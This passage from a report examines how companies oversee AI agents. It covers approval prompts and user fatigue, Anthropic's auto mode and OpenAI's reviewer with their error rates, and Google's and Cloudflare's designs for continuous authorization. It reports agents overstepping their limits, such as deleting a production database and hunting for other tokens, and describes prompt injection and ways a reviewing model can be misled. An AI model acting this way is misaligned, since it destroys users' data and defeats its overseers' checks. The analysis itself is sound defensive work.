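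The software that carries out an action is better placed to record it than the agent. A database that executes a deletion can log the command and the identity in the token, whatever the agent later writes about it. In Red Hat's demonstration, software separate from the agents handles the tokens, attaches the identities and decides what to allow, so an agent cannot change whose name appears in the log. The company must also keep the log outside the reach of the agent's permissions, or an agent that can delete a production database might delete the log too.

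An agent's explanation can still help an investigator understand why the agent acted, if the company stores the explanation separately from the other records and labels it as the agent's own account. The investigator can then compare it with those records.

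## Approval prompts and the automatic checks that replace them

An approval prompt, unlike a log entry, stops the agent until a person answers. A coding agent may send hundreds of prompts in a day, and users approve almost all of them, often without reading them. The case for relaxing a check is strongest here, because software can now catch many of the dangerous commands that tired users let through.

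### Why users stop reading prompts

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which it asks before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands. A shell command is a line of text that tells the computer to do something, such as copy a folder or start a program. The user can allow or refuse each command when asked, or write rules that allow or refuse certain commands in advance.

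Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so these rates do not prove that users were careless. Anthropic contrasts them with how users respond to the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, which they reject 39% of the time. Users are clearly willing to refuse, although they may reject a plan simply because they would prefer another design.

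A test that Anthropic ran through a research company gives better evidence of carelessness. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

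The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also sells the automatic alternative. A smaller experiment had a much better result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the seven. They read plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. The two studies differ too much to show which of these differences helped, but people can do better than 13.6%.

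Being careful or knowing the risks does not seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action this way, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly.

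*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust. This weakens the argument that a good record earns an agent more freedom, because approvals given without reading the requests provide very little evidence about the agent's actions.

Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information. NIST calls the general problem "consent fatigue".

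### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

An experienced user may have a better reason to stop approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study Anthropic published in early 2026. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

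Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, but those who let the agent work have to step in when it goes wrong. Part of the increase in automatic approval may reflect users learning how to change Claude Code's default setting, which at the time was to ask for approval.

These users still monitored their agents to some extent, since they interrupted them. But the developers in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey interrupted mainly to steer the work. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

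Users also need time to interrupt an agent. An attentive user could stop one halfway through a bad redesign, but PocketOS's agent deleted the production database in nine seconds.

### How a second model judges actions

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Some routine actions, such as reading files, go ahead without this review.

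The second model sees the user's messages and the actions the agent has proposed. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent cannot talk the second model into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of web pages and files, because an outsider could have planted instructions in them. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent if something looks like prompt injection.

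The review has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again and reasons before deciding.

The model applies more than 20 default rules about what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security, using systems or code the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing reviews on shared systems. The model must also decide whether the user authorized the action. Under Anthropic's rules, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorize deleting them in bulk. Another of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the PocketOS case, which happened a month later. In the example, an agent began searching for other tokens after a login error. Auto mode should block that search because the tokens might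 be intended for a different task.

When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is present. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company. The reviewing model should never approve these, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If Anthropic's server fails to return a decision, Claude Code refuses the action.

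Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the mode in isolated environments. Auto mode became the default on most plans in August and is now the default for interactive use on every plan. The exception is organizations that use Anthropic's HIPAA configuration for health data, whose sessions start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but cannot reach the network. If it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the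 other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

### Missed actions and false alarms

Before releasing auto mode, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Auto mode also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number", but it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which got through, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

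Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and five are harmful. If *f* is the share of harmless actions that a check blocks and *m* is the share of harmful ones it misses, then each day the check produces

995 × *f* needless blocks and 5 × *m* missed actions.

If five of 1,000 actions are harmful, an automatic check with Anthropic's error rates would needlessly block about four actions and miss 0.85 of the harmful ones. A user who has to approve every action would receive 995 needless prompts and, at the testers' rate, miss 4.3 of the five harmful actions.

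| Check | Harmless actions stopped per day | Harmful actions missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| Person who catches 13.6% | 995 | 4.3 |
| Auto mode | 4 | 0.85 |
| Auto mode's quick first stage only | 85 | 0.33 |

A user who approved 97% of requests without reading any of them would do worse than the testers, missing 4.85 of the five on average. A careful person who caught 95% would miss only one every four days, but would need nearly three hours to read 1,000 requests at ten seconds each, which most people will not do every day. Needless blocks in auto mode also disturb the user less than prompts do, since the agent usually finds another way to continue.

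Auto mode still misses 17 harmful actions in a month of 20 working days, and it may encourage people to give agents more work. Suppose a user who reviews every action herself has time for only 200 a day, one of them harmful. At the testers' rate, she would miss 0.86 harmful actions a day, about as many as auto mode misses in 1,000 actions. Auto mode misses a much smaller share of harmful actions, but giving the agent five times as much work cancels that improvement.

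The last row of the table shows why Anthropic added a second stage. Using the first stage alone would prevent about one more harmful action every two days, but it would also add 81 needless blocks a day. If those extra blocks led more than about one user in nine to turn the check off, more harmful actions would get through on average than with both stages. OpenAI made a similar choice with a code-review agent, accepting that it would find somewhat fewer problems so that developers would trust it and keep using it.

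### How far the error rates can be trusted

The results depend heavily on which actions researchers test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets or acceptable risk were not. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went too far. It also wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions it reviewed. If all five harmful actions in the example were of this kind, auto mode would miss about four, almost as many as the testers missed. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to their harder requests. They did not test people on the same actions.

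Anthropic's August figures are better than its earlier ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. It blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. For users like these, a prompt on every action would add almost nothing to the automatic check.

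Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode missed 12% of invented attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode, so the result is much stronger evidence that the models resist prompt injection than that auto mode blocks it.

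Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. They also report that human and AI testers misled it into approving commands. They do not expect this kind of check to ever provide a guarantee. It also would not reliably stop a model that was deliberately hiding its intentions.

### Which actions still need a person

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. AWS went further after the Kiro interruption and required another employee's review for production access.

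A person's time is best spent reviewing actions that nobody can undo. If nobody stops an agent from deleting a file that the company can restore, the mistake takes a few minutes to fix, but a published secret stays public. An expensive action, such as renting hundreds of servers, can also justify a prompt even if it is reversible. A company could set a spending limit and ask someone only when a request exceeds it, much as a broker's soft block sends an unusual order to an employee.

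People are also useful when an action may fall outside the task. The user knows what she meant, while a reviewing model has to infer it from her messages. Anthropic found its model better at recognizing danger than at judging whether the user had agreed to it. In August it gave the example of an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing records but tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch. When the mismatch is less obvious, it would make sense to ask the user.

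Even when the right actions are sent to a person, the person may decide badly. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, but the requests described each action without identifying it as outside the task.

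Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the simulated assistant asked. When it asked about actions beyond the task, participants approved two-thirds of them.

### What the reviewer needs to see

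Most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The command may not reveal what will happen. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which developers use to remove temporary files. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, which may be only files that the computer can rebuild, or the source code and its whole history.

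Their system, Caper, runs a command in a sandbox without network access before anyone approves it. Caper then lists what the command changed, which protected files it read and whether it tried to connect to anything. A separate model compares these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier state.

The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a program did hidden damage and 102 matching tasks with the same request and command but a harmless program. A model that saw the conversation but not the effects allowed 17.6% of the harmful tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. When the model saw the effects, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. When a model only predicted the effects, it allowed less harm but still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. The median decision took about three seconds with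 or without the list of effects.

In the same study, the researchers also tested auto mode, though with an OpenAI model as the reviewer. Harm remained in 62.7% of the tasks with hidden damage, compared with 71.6% with no approval. When they replaced the reviewer with Caper, the figure fell to 6.9%.

These results concern models, and a person might still approve a list of effects without reading it. There is some evidence that better information helps people too. Developers who inspected diffs, which show a file's contents before and after a change, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review, though people who inspect diffs may simply be more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user can recover from the action.

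A useful prompt in the PocketOS case would have shown that the volume held the live database, that Railway would erase it immediately, and that the agent's task concerned only the staging environment. The command alone showed none of this. Some effects, though, cannot be tried out in advance. Caper cannot undo a payment or message once it leaves the sandbox, so the prompt has to show the amount and recipient before the agent sends it.

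Users can also approve a plan instead of each step. Users evidently think about plans, since they reject so many. But PocketOS could not have foreseen the deletion from a plan to "fix the login problem," so software still has to compare the agent's actions with the plan.

### Removing the person without removing the check

The evidence on fatigue supports having software instead of a person review most of an agent's actions, but not removing review altogether. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, for example, only the reviewer changes, and the agent keeps the same sandbox and network and file limits.

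If people ignore approval prompts, that is a reason to install an automatic check. At Anthropic's rates, the check would stop about four of the five harmful actions in the example, with four needless blocks. The best argument for dropping both the prompts and the automatic check is that a prompt people ignore is barely a check. In the example, removing the testers' approval would let through only 0.7 more harmful actions a day. If no automatic check existed, a company might reasonably decide that stopping so few was not worth 1,000 prompts.

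Codex lets most actions run without review by a person or a model because its sandbox limits the damage they can do. That justification would apply even if users read every prompt carefully, but it fails if the sandbox contains a token that works outside it, as PocketOS's staging environment did.

Trębacz and colleagues hope agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees, but say they do not yet. Even then, as with Kiro, having those permissions would not justify skipping the checks that employees face.

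Logs also matter more when a model approves actions instead of a person. A person has at least a chance to notice what they approve, but if a model approves an action, nobody may know about it until something breaks. Only 20% of the developers in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

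## Google's and Cloudflare's designs for checking every action

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's reviewer each check one user's agent, but a large company has to check many agents and employees across all the systems they share. In 2026, Google and Cloudflare each published a design for checking every action automatically. Google's design uses more information to judge each action, while Cloudflare's narrows the range of actions each agent can take.

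### BeyondCorp and its human users

Both designs build on BeyondCorp, a security model that Google introduced in 2014. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) described how Google was ending automatic trust for people on its internal network. An employee would get the same access from a coffee shop as from her desk, because access would depend on who she was and which device she was using. This was an early case of what NIST later defined as zero trust.

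In Google's example, an engineer opens the site where the company's programmers review code. Her laptop presents a certificate showing that Google manages it. She logs in with a second factor and receives a token. A proxy in front of the site then checks every request to confirm that she belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is in good standing, and that Google's current level of trust in both is high enough. A laptop that lacks recent updates may get a lower level of trust.

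The proxy checks every request, but it mostly repeats one decision, whether this person may use this application on this device. An application's owner could set stricter rules for, say, editing a bug report than for reading it. But an engineer who opened every file on the site would normally pass the same check as one who opened a single file.

BeyondCorp also assumes that the user is a person at a device. Unlike an agent, a person can supply a second factor and works slowly enough that a colleague might notice something odd before much harm is done.

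### Beyond Zero

In May 2026, Valente and Zalewski (2026) described Google's successor to BeyondCorp in *Beyond Zero*. It would decide separately whether to allow each action on each resource, such as exporting one particular document. The same rules would apply to employees and agents, whether they reached the document through a web page or a programming interface.

The design has two layers. Fixed rules form a "floor" that always applies. A reasoning engine built from AI models sits above it and evaluates who is acting, what data they want, what they are supposed to be working on and what they have done recently. The engine can then add requirements beyond those in the fixed rules.

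These decisions have to be fast. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls during a task. If each check took five milliseconds to compare stored facts, the checks would add five seconds. If a model took three seconds to make each decision, about as long as Caper takes, the checks would add 50 minutes.

Valente and Zalewski therefore have AI models do much of the reasoning in advance. The models read personnel records, project assignments and the company's documents, and reduce them to short attributes. One attribute might record that an employee's current assignment involves only customers A, B and C, and another that a document is highly confidential. When someone requests the document, the engine only has to compare the two. Slower analysis runs separately and adds attributes for later decisions. It might find that an employee has opened 500% more files than her peers.

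This saves time but relies on remembered results, which Saltzer and Schroeder advised engineers to distrust. If an employee changes teams in the morning and the personnel system doesn't record the change until evening, the engine will use the wrong assignment all day.

The engine can allow an action, deny it or issue a challenge. A challenge might require the employee to type a justification, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. For more serious risks, the system can impose a "containment", which removes some or all of the employee's access. Some containments end when she passes a challenge, but others last until the security team has interviewed her and her manager.

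In one of Valente and Zalewski's scenarios, an administrator logs in as usual but looks up answers to basic questions about the system in another window. The account then runs a burst of risky operations, fast enough to suggest that an agent is helping. The engine blocks the operations until the administrator touches a security key, which a thief with only the password could not do. A new or forgetful administrator might trigger the same challenge but could clear it in a second by touching the key.

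### SalesGenie and the planning document

Valente and Zalewski's main example is SalesGenie, an imaginary agent that a company has authorized to read sales reports. While working on a task for an employee, SalesGenie tries to open a sensitive strategic planning document in Google Drive. Under BeyondCorp, the system would check that the employee and the agent had valid certificates and that both could read sales reports. Both would pass, and SalesGenie would get the document even though it is not a sales report.

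Beyond Zero also compares the document with the employee's work. She handles financial-services customers in the Northeast, and her risk score is raised because she recently tried to open other data unrelated to her assignment. The document is in the company's most sensitive class because someone could use it for insider trading, and normally only the strategy and finance teams open it. Company policy requires a relevant work assignment for anything in that class, and she doesn't have one, so the engine issues two challenges. She must confirm that she meant SalesGenie to open the document, and she must get approval from the team that owns it.

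A slower analysis then examines her recent activity. In the example, she fails the challenges, the analysis finds signs that she has been trying to take data out of the company, and the system cuts off her access. Valente and Zalewski expect software to make nearly all such decisions and people to review only a tiny percentage.

Approval from the owning team, here the strategy team, is the more useful of the two challenges because that team has its own reasons to refuse. A dishonest employee will certainly confirm whatever her agent proposes, and a careless one may do the same, as Yan's participants often did.

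However, the rule that stops SalesGenie is fixed. The company may need AI to classify the document and keep track of assignments, but once it has those attributes, simple software can detect a mismatch. An ordinary list of who may open the document might also have stopped SalesGenie. Valente and Zalewski consider such lists too coarse, and somebody would have to update each one as employees changed projects.

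### The Agent Access Model

Cloudflare published its alternative, Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, in August 2026. The design aims to remove most harmful options before an agent can choose them. The main example is an agent that runs every night for a company's finance team. It compares a payment processor's report with two of the company's ledgers and posts a short summary to the finance chat channel.

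Someone at the company first approves a template that lists what the task requires. The agent may fetch the report, read the two ledgers, contact the processor's support service about certain exceptions and post the summary. Before each run, software reduces the list to actions that everyone concerned has the authority to allow. In symbols, the agent's ceiling is

*C* = *T* ∩ *P* ∩ *S* ∩ *R*,

where *T* is the set of actions in the template, *P* is what the principal may do, *S* is what the agent service may do, and *R* is what the data's owners and the company's policies permit. If the principal has lost access to one ledger since the template was approved, the agent cannot read that ledger tonight.

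The agent's software then receives a credential that identifies the agent, the principal and the task, and expires when the task ends. In the example, the ceiling lasts ten minutes. The credential works only with a secret key held by the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, so a thief who copied only the credential could not use it. The model never receives the key.

Under the standard that Silverlock suggests, the key's proof covers a request's type and address but not its contents. An agent could therefore get approval for a message to one person and send it to another. To prevent this, the harness must finalize the whole request before the check and send exactly that version.

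Two separate layers enforce the ceiling, so a fault in one should not disable the other. The harness refuses any tool call that the policy does not list, and it can distinguish reading a record from changing it. The network blocks connections to unapproved destinations in case the agent gets around the harness.

The agent's permissions also shrink during the task, through what Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. When the processor's report arrives, the harness classifies it as protected and holds it back from the model. The system then removes the agent's access to the processor and its support service, leaving only the ledgers and the finance channel. The harness cancels or finishes old work, and the network closes any affected connections. The harness releases the report only after every component has confirmed the change.

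If *Dₖ* is the set of actions that the *k*th protected event removes, the agent's permissions after that event are

*Cₖ* = *Cₖ₋₁* \ *Dₖ*.

The rule never adds an action back, and even a person cannot do so during the task. It depends on what has already happened as well as on the new request, like the running total that would have stopped Knight's orders.

Suppose an attacker has planted a sentence in one of the ledgers telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case "for audit", and the agent tries to do so. Its template originally allowed it to contact support, but it lost that permission before it read the report, so the harness blocks the request. The network would also block a direct connection.

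The agent cannot hide the data in its summary either. Software outside the model checks the result against a fixed format that permits only a status and totals, with no free text, then posts it to one fixed channel.

An activity log records refused attempts, along with the agent, the task and the principal. The harness, the network and the other controls write these entries, not the model. Silverlock acknowledges that the log will have gaps where traffic is encrypted or bypasses the controls.

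The example also shows a drawback of this protection. The agent can find a discrepancy only after reading the report, but by then it has lost access to the support service it might need to resolve the problem. The company would have to start a new task, which would begin with the same restrictions if it received the protected data, unless an authorized step first reclassified the data as less sensitive.

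### Better judgement or less to misuse

Silverlock presents the two designs as compatible, and they do overlap, since Beyond Zero has fixed limits and the Agent Access Model checks every action. A year earlier, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) had recommended carefully limiting agents' powers and combining fixed controls with defences based on reasoning. The companies differ in which kind of protection they expect to rely on most.

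In Google's SalesGenie example, Cloudflare's harness would refuse the planning document because the agent's template would list only the sales reports. The employee's region and risk score would not be considered. Cloudflare's reconciliation agent would be harder for Google's engine to judge, because contacting support is a normal part of the agent's job. The engine would have to detect that sending the full account history was abnormal, even though the attacker said it was for an audit.

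Cloudflare's approach works best when a company can list what a task needs. That is easy for a nightly reconciliation but difficult for a coding agent that has to find and fix an unfamiliar fault. If the company lists too much, the ceiling gives little protection. If PocketOS had allowed its agent to reach Railway to work on the staging environment, the encrypted connection could have carried a command to delete either a staging volume or the production one. Silverlock notes that network controls can usually identify where traffic is going but often not what it does, so the harness would have had to tell the two commands apart.

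Narrow permissions are a good reason to ask people for approval less often. In Silverlock's model, most actions within the permission ceiling go ahead without approval, and people spend their time on templates and a few high-risk actions. A small enough set of permissions also reduces the need for a reasoning engine.

But narrow permissions do not justify dropping authorization or logs. The Trust Ratchet requires more checking than an ordinary role, because an action that was acceptable at the start of the task may not be acceptable later. Hardy's capabilities would remove the separate check on each file, but they would not by themselves revoke a permission when an agent read something sensitive.

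An agent can also do some harm even when its permissions are limited to what its task requires. The planted sentence could have been an instruction for the reconciliation agent to report that the accounts matched when they did not. The system would post that report because the format allows it and the finance channel is an approved destination.

Cloudflare's design is stricter with agents than most companies are with people. At most companies, an accountant doing the reconciliation by hand could read the report and then write to the processor's support service. Silverlock justifies the difference by arguing that an agent can read a table and send it outside the company before controls designed for people take effect. Cloudflare's internal rule is more modest. Using AI should never give employees more permission in its main record systems than they have without it.

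The ceiling is harder to define when an agent serves several people. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, and both use the same agent in a shared channel. The agent leaks the figures if it uses them to answer Bob, but it becomes less useful to Alice if it uses only what both may see. Silverlock does not claim to have solved this problem, and cites tests in simulated office work that found privacy violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%.

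### Misleading the reasoning engine

Silverlock's main objection to judging intent is that an attacker can influence the evidence. Planted text that misleads an agent may also mislead the software that judges whether the agent's action serves the user's purpose. Google faces this problem in a product as well as in a paper. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a service in which a language model compares each tool call with the user's request, the conversation and rules the company has written in plain English. If a user asks for a summary of her calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the service should block the email.

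According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the product first applies fixed rules that determine whether an agent may reach a tool, and these rules deny access by default. Only calls that pass them go on to the model, and only if the company has switched that check on. An attacker who completely fooled the model would therefore gain only what the fixed rules already allowed.

InfoQ's *Beyond Zero*, a news article about the reaction to Google's design, quotes a commenter who calls "non-deterministic access controls" a terrible idea, because an AI model may not give the same answer twice. The same reasoning answers part of this objection. A model that can only add restrictions cannot grant anything the fixed rules forbid, though it may still be unpredictable about what it blocks.

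Valente and Zalewski do suggest, however, that the engine might eventually waive a security-key touch for someone who logs in at the usual hour from the usual place. An attacker who imitated those habits would then face fewer checks. The suggestion is reasonable for low-risk work, and it would exempt people on much the same grounds as a good record might exempt an agent. But to keep the advantage of a fixed minimum of checks, a company would have to always require the security key wherever a stolen password could do serious harm.

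Fixed rules are also better for some decisions. In one of its examples, Google Cloud uses a plain-English rule against automatic refunds of more than $75, which should stop an agent from refunding an $89 order. Ordinary code can compare those two amounts without error, as brokers' software does under the market access rule. A language model is more useful for decisions that a company cannot reduce to a comparison, such as whether an email belongs to the task the user described.

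### Outages of the checking system

On 12 June 2025, Google and Cloudflare both had outages of the kind Rose and colleagues had warned about, in which a checking system fails and stops legitimate work.

Google's Service Control system checks that each request to the company's cloud services is authorized and within the customer's quota. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes an outage that began when a policy change containing blank fields spread around the world within seconds. The blank fields triggered, for the first time, a fault in quota-checking code that Google had added two weeks earlier, and Service Control crashed everywhere. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code within 40, but one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

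Cloudflare's outage began when an outside storage provider failed. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, explain that the company's login service, Access, needed the stored data to identify users and apply its policies. Without that data, Access rejected every login that depended on a user's identity. The outage lasted two hours and 28 minutes. Some administrators who were already connected to servers could keep working, but the system failed to save the logs of their commands.

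Programs that logged in with service tokens kept running while people were locked out, because their lighter check did not depend on the missing identity data. This is an advantage of exempting software, but agents would lose it under the Agent Access Model, because their permissions would depend on shared information about their principals and tasks.

The companies drew different lessons about what should happen when a check is unavailable. Google promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them "fail open", so that requests could continue if a check failed. Cloudflare designed Access to fail closed, and Silverlock wants the same for the system that controls agents. Neither choice suits every check. Letting a customer exceed a quota for two hours costs some money, but an agent sending out protected data for that long could do permanent damage.

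Companies can also make the failure less likely. Cloudflare had moved to a single storage provider earlier in 2025 to simplify its systems. *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) acknowledges that the company knew this increased the risk. After the outage, Cloudflare sped up work to end its dependence on any one provider. Silverlock's two enforcement layers add some protection, but they share a task policy and a record of what an agent has lost, so a fault in that shared information could still affect both.

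An attacker might try to control the decision system instead of disabling it. In Google's design, someone who could edit personnel records might invent a work assignment, and in Cloudflare's, someone who could approve templates might create one with a very high ceiling. The people and programs that maintain this information would need strict checks of their own. Google's design also has fixed rules, and Cloudflare's never gives an agent authority its principal lacks. These limits reduce what an attacker can do with a false record or template, unless the attacker can change them too.

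### Useful work that the rules block

Silverlock concedes that a broad rule will stop harmless actions along with harmful ones, especially while the company's classifications are crude, and proposes using the activity log to review templates. The system recommends removing a permission that agents never use over many successful runs, and adding one when its refusal keeps causing a legitimate task to fail. A person decides whether to make each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, and an unused permission might exist for a rare emergency. Changes apply only to later tasks.

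Google's alternative is the challenge, which, unlike an outright refusal, gives an employee a way to continue. The engine must still be very accurate, because Valente and Zalewski expect it to handle thousands of decisions a second. At 1,000 a second, it would make 86.4 million a day. If it interrupted 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate at which auto mode wrongly blocked them, it would cause nearly 350,000 false alarms a day. Most decisions would therefore have to rest on precise rules, with judgements about intent limited to a few risky cases.

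Google's rollout of BeyondCorp shows a practical way to find bad rules before they take effect. Google first installed software on employees' devices that recorded the network traffic the new rules would have blocked, without blocking it. It turned on blocking for a user only after more than 99.99% of that user's traffic over 30 days had complied with the rules. With approval, employees could also get temporary exemptions for work that the new system did not yet support.

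A company could test rules for agents in the same way, though it might need a higher threshold. An agent that makes 5,000 calls an hour, 99.99% of them acceptable, would still be blocked once every two hours on average. Its template should also come from a period when nobody was attacking the agent, or the company may approve the attacker's actions as normal.

### Evidence from deployment

Neither *Beyond Zero* nor *The Agent Access Model* reports measured results for its own design, such as the share of attacks it stops, the share of legitimate actions it blocks or the delay it adds. SalesGenie and the reconciliation agent are invented examples.

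In July, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) wrote in *Going Beyond Zero* that Google's early internal prototypes and deployments showed "improved access abuse detection" and better protection of intellectual property, but they gave no figures. According to InfoQ, Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, said that the paper was aspirational and that Google had not built all the components. Narraway likened this to Google's approach in 2014, but Ward and Beyer had more progress to report at that stage, since most of Google's work processes already qualified for BeyondCorp.

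Google's related product for customers is also new. Pogorelec reported in November that it was still in preview, the stage before general release (*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, 2026).

Cloudflare has built some of the ideas in its model into products. Cloudflare OS, its open-source platform for agents and apps, starts each agent with no access. A person can then grant the agent one resource at a time without giving it the underlying credential. InfoQ (2026) reports that the platform can also hide sensitive database columns, limit the rate of requests and require a person's approval for destructive actions. Cloudflare built a separate tool, WriteGuard, before it let agents change more of its internal systems, because it could not rely on every employee to watch every tool call. According to Cloudflare's *Everything we launched during Agents Week*,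 WriteGuard was entering a private beta for customers in August.

These products show that companies can build parts of both designs, and that Cloudflare was unwilling to give its own agents wider powers without further checks. They do not yet show how often the checks catch harmful actions or interrupt useful ones. Google has promised more papers with data from its own use but has not said when they will appear.

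## Research on continuous authorization

Google's and Cloudflare's designs both reevaluate an agent's permissions during a task. Researchers call this continuous authorization, and the idea is much older than AI agents. Unlike the companies' papers, recent studies define precisely when an earlier approval is no longer valid and measure how well enforcement works.

### Usage control

Ordinary access control makes one decision, before access begins. In 2004 Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu published a broader model, usage control, in which the system keeps deciding whether to allow access after it has begun, and can withdraw it. The decision may depend on attributes that change, including ones that the use itself changes.

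In a prepaid phone call, for example, the phone company checks the caller's balance before connecting the call, reduces it during the call, and cuts the caller off when it reaches zero. The running total that could have stopped Knight's router works the same way, since each accepted order changes the total used to decide whether to accept the next one.

An agent can delete a database too quickly for the action to be interrupted the way a phone call can be, so monitoring usually has to cover the agent's whole task. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) therefore asks how much freedom to act the agent should still have, rather than whether a single use may continue.

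### Between the check and the effect

A program can check a permission, wait, and then act after the permission has changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Agents lengthen the wait by queuing actions, retrying them and passing them to other agents. Shajari cites an example from the security organization OWASP in which a user lowers the spending limit after a purchasing agent gets approval for an order, but the purchase still goes through on the old token.

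The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report and queues it for delivery. Before the report goes out, the recipient's contact details may change or the reviewer may withdraw approval. If no delivery confirmation arrives, the assistant can't tell whether a retry would send the report twice.

Old approvals were apparently also why some transfers from Binance went through after it suspended withdrawals.

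Checking more often shortens the wait. To eliminate it, a system has to compare the approval with the current rules when the action takes effect, and prevent the rules from changing between the comparison and the action.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

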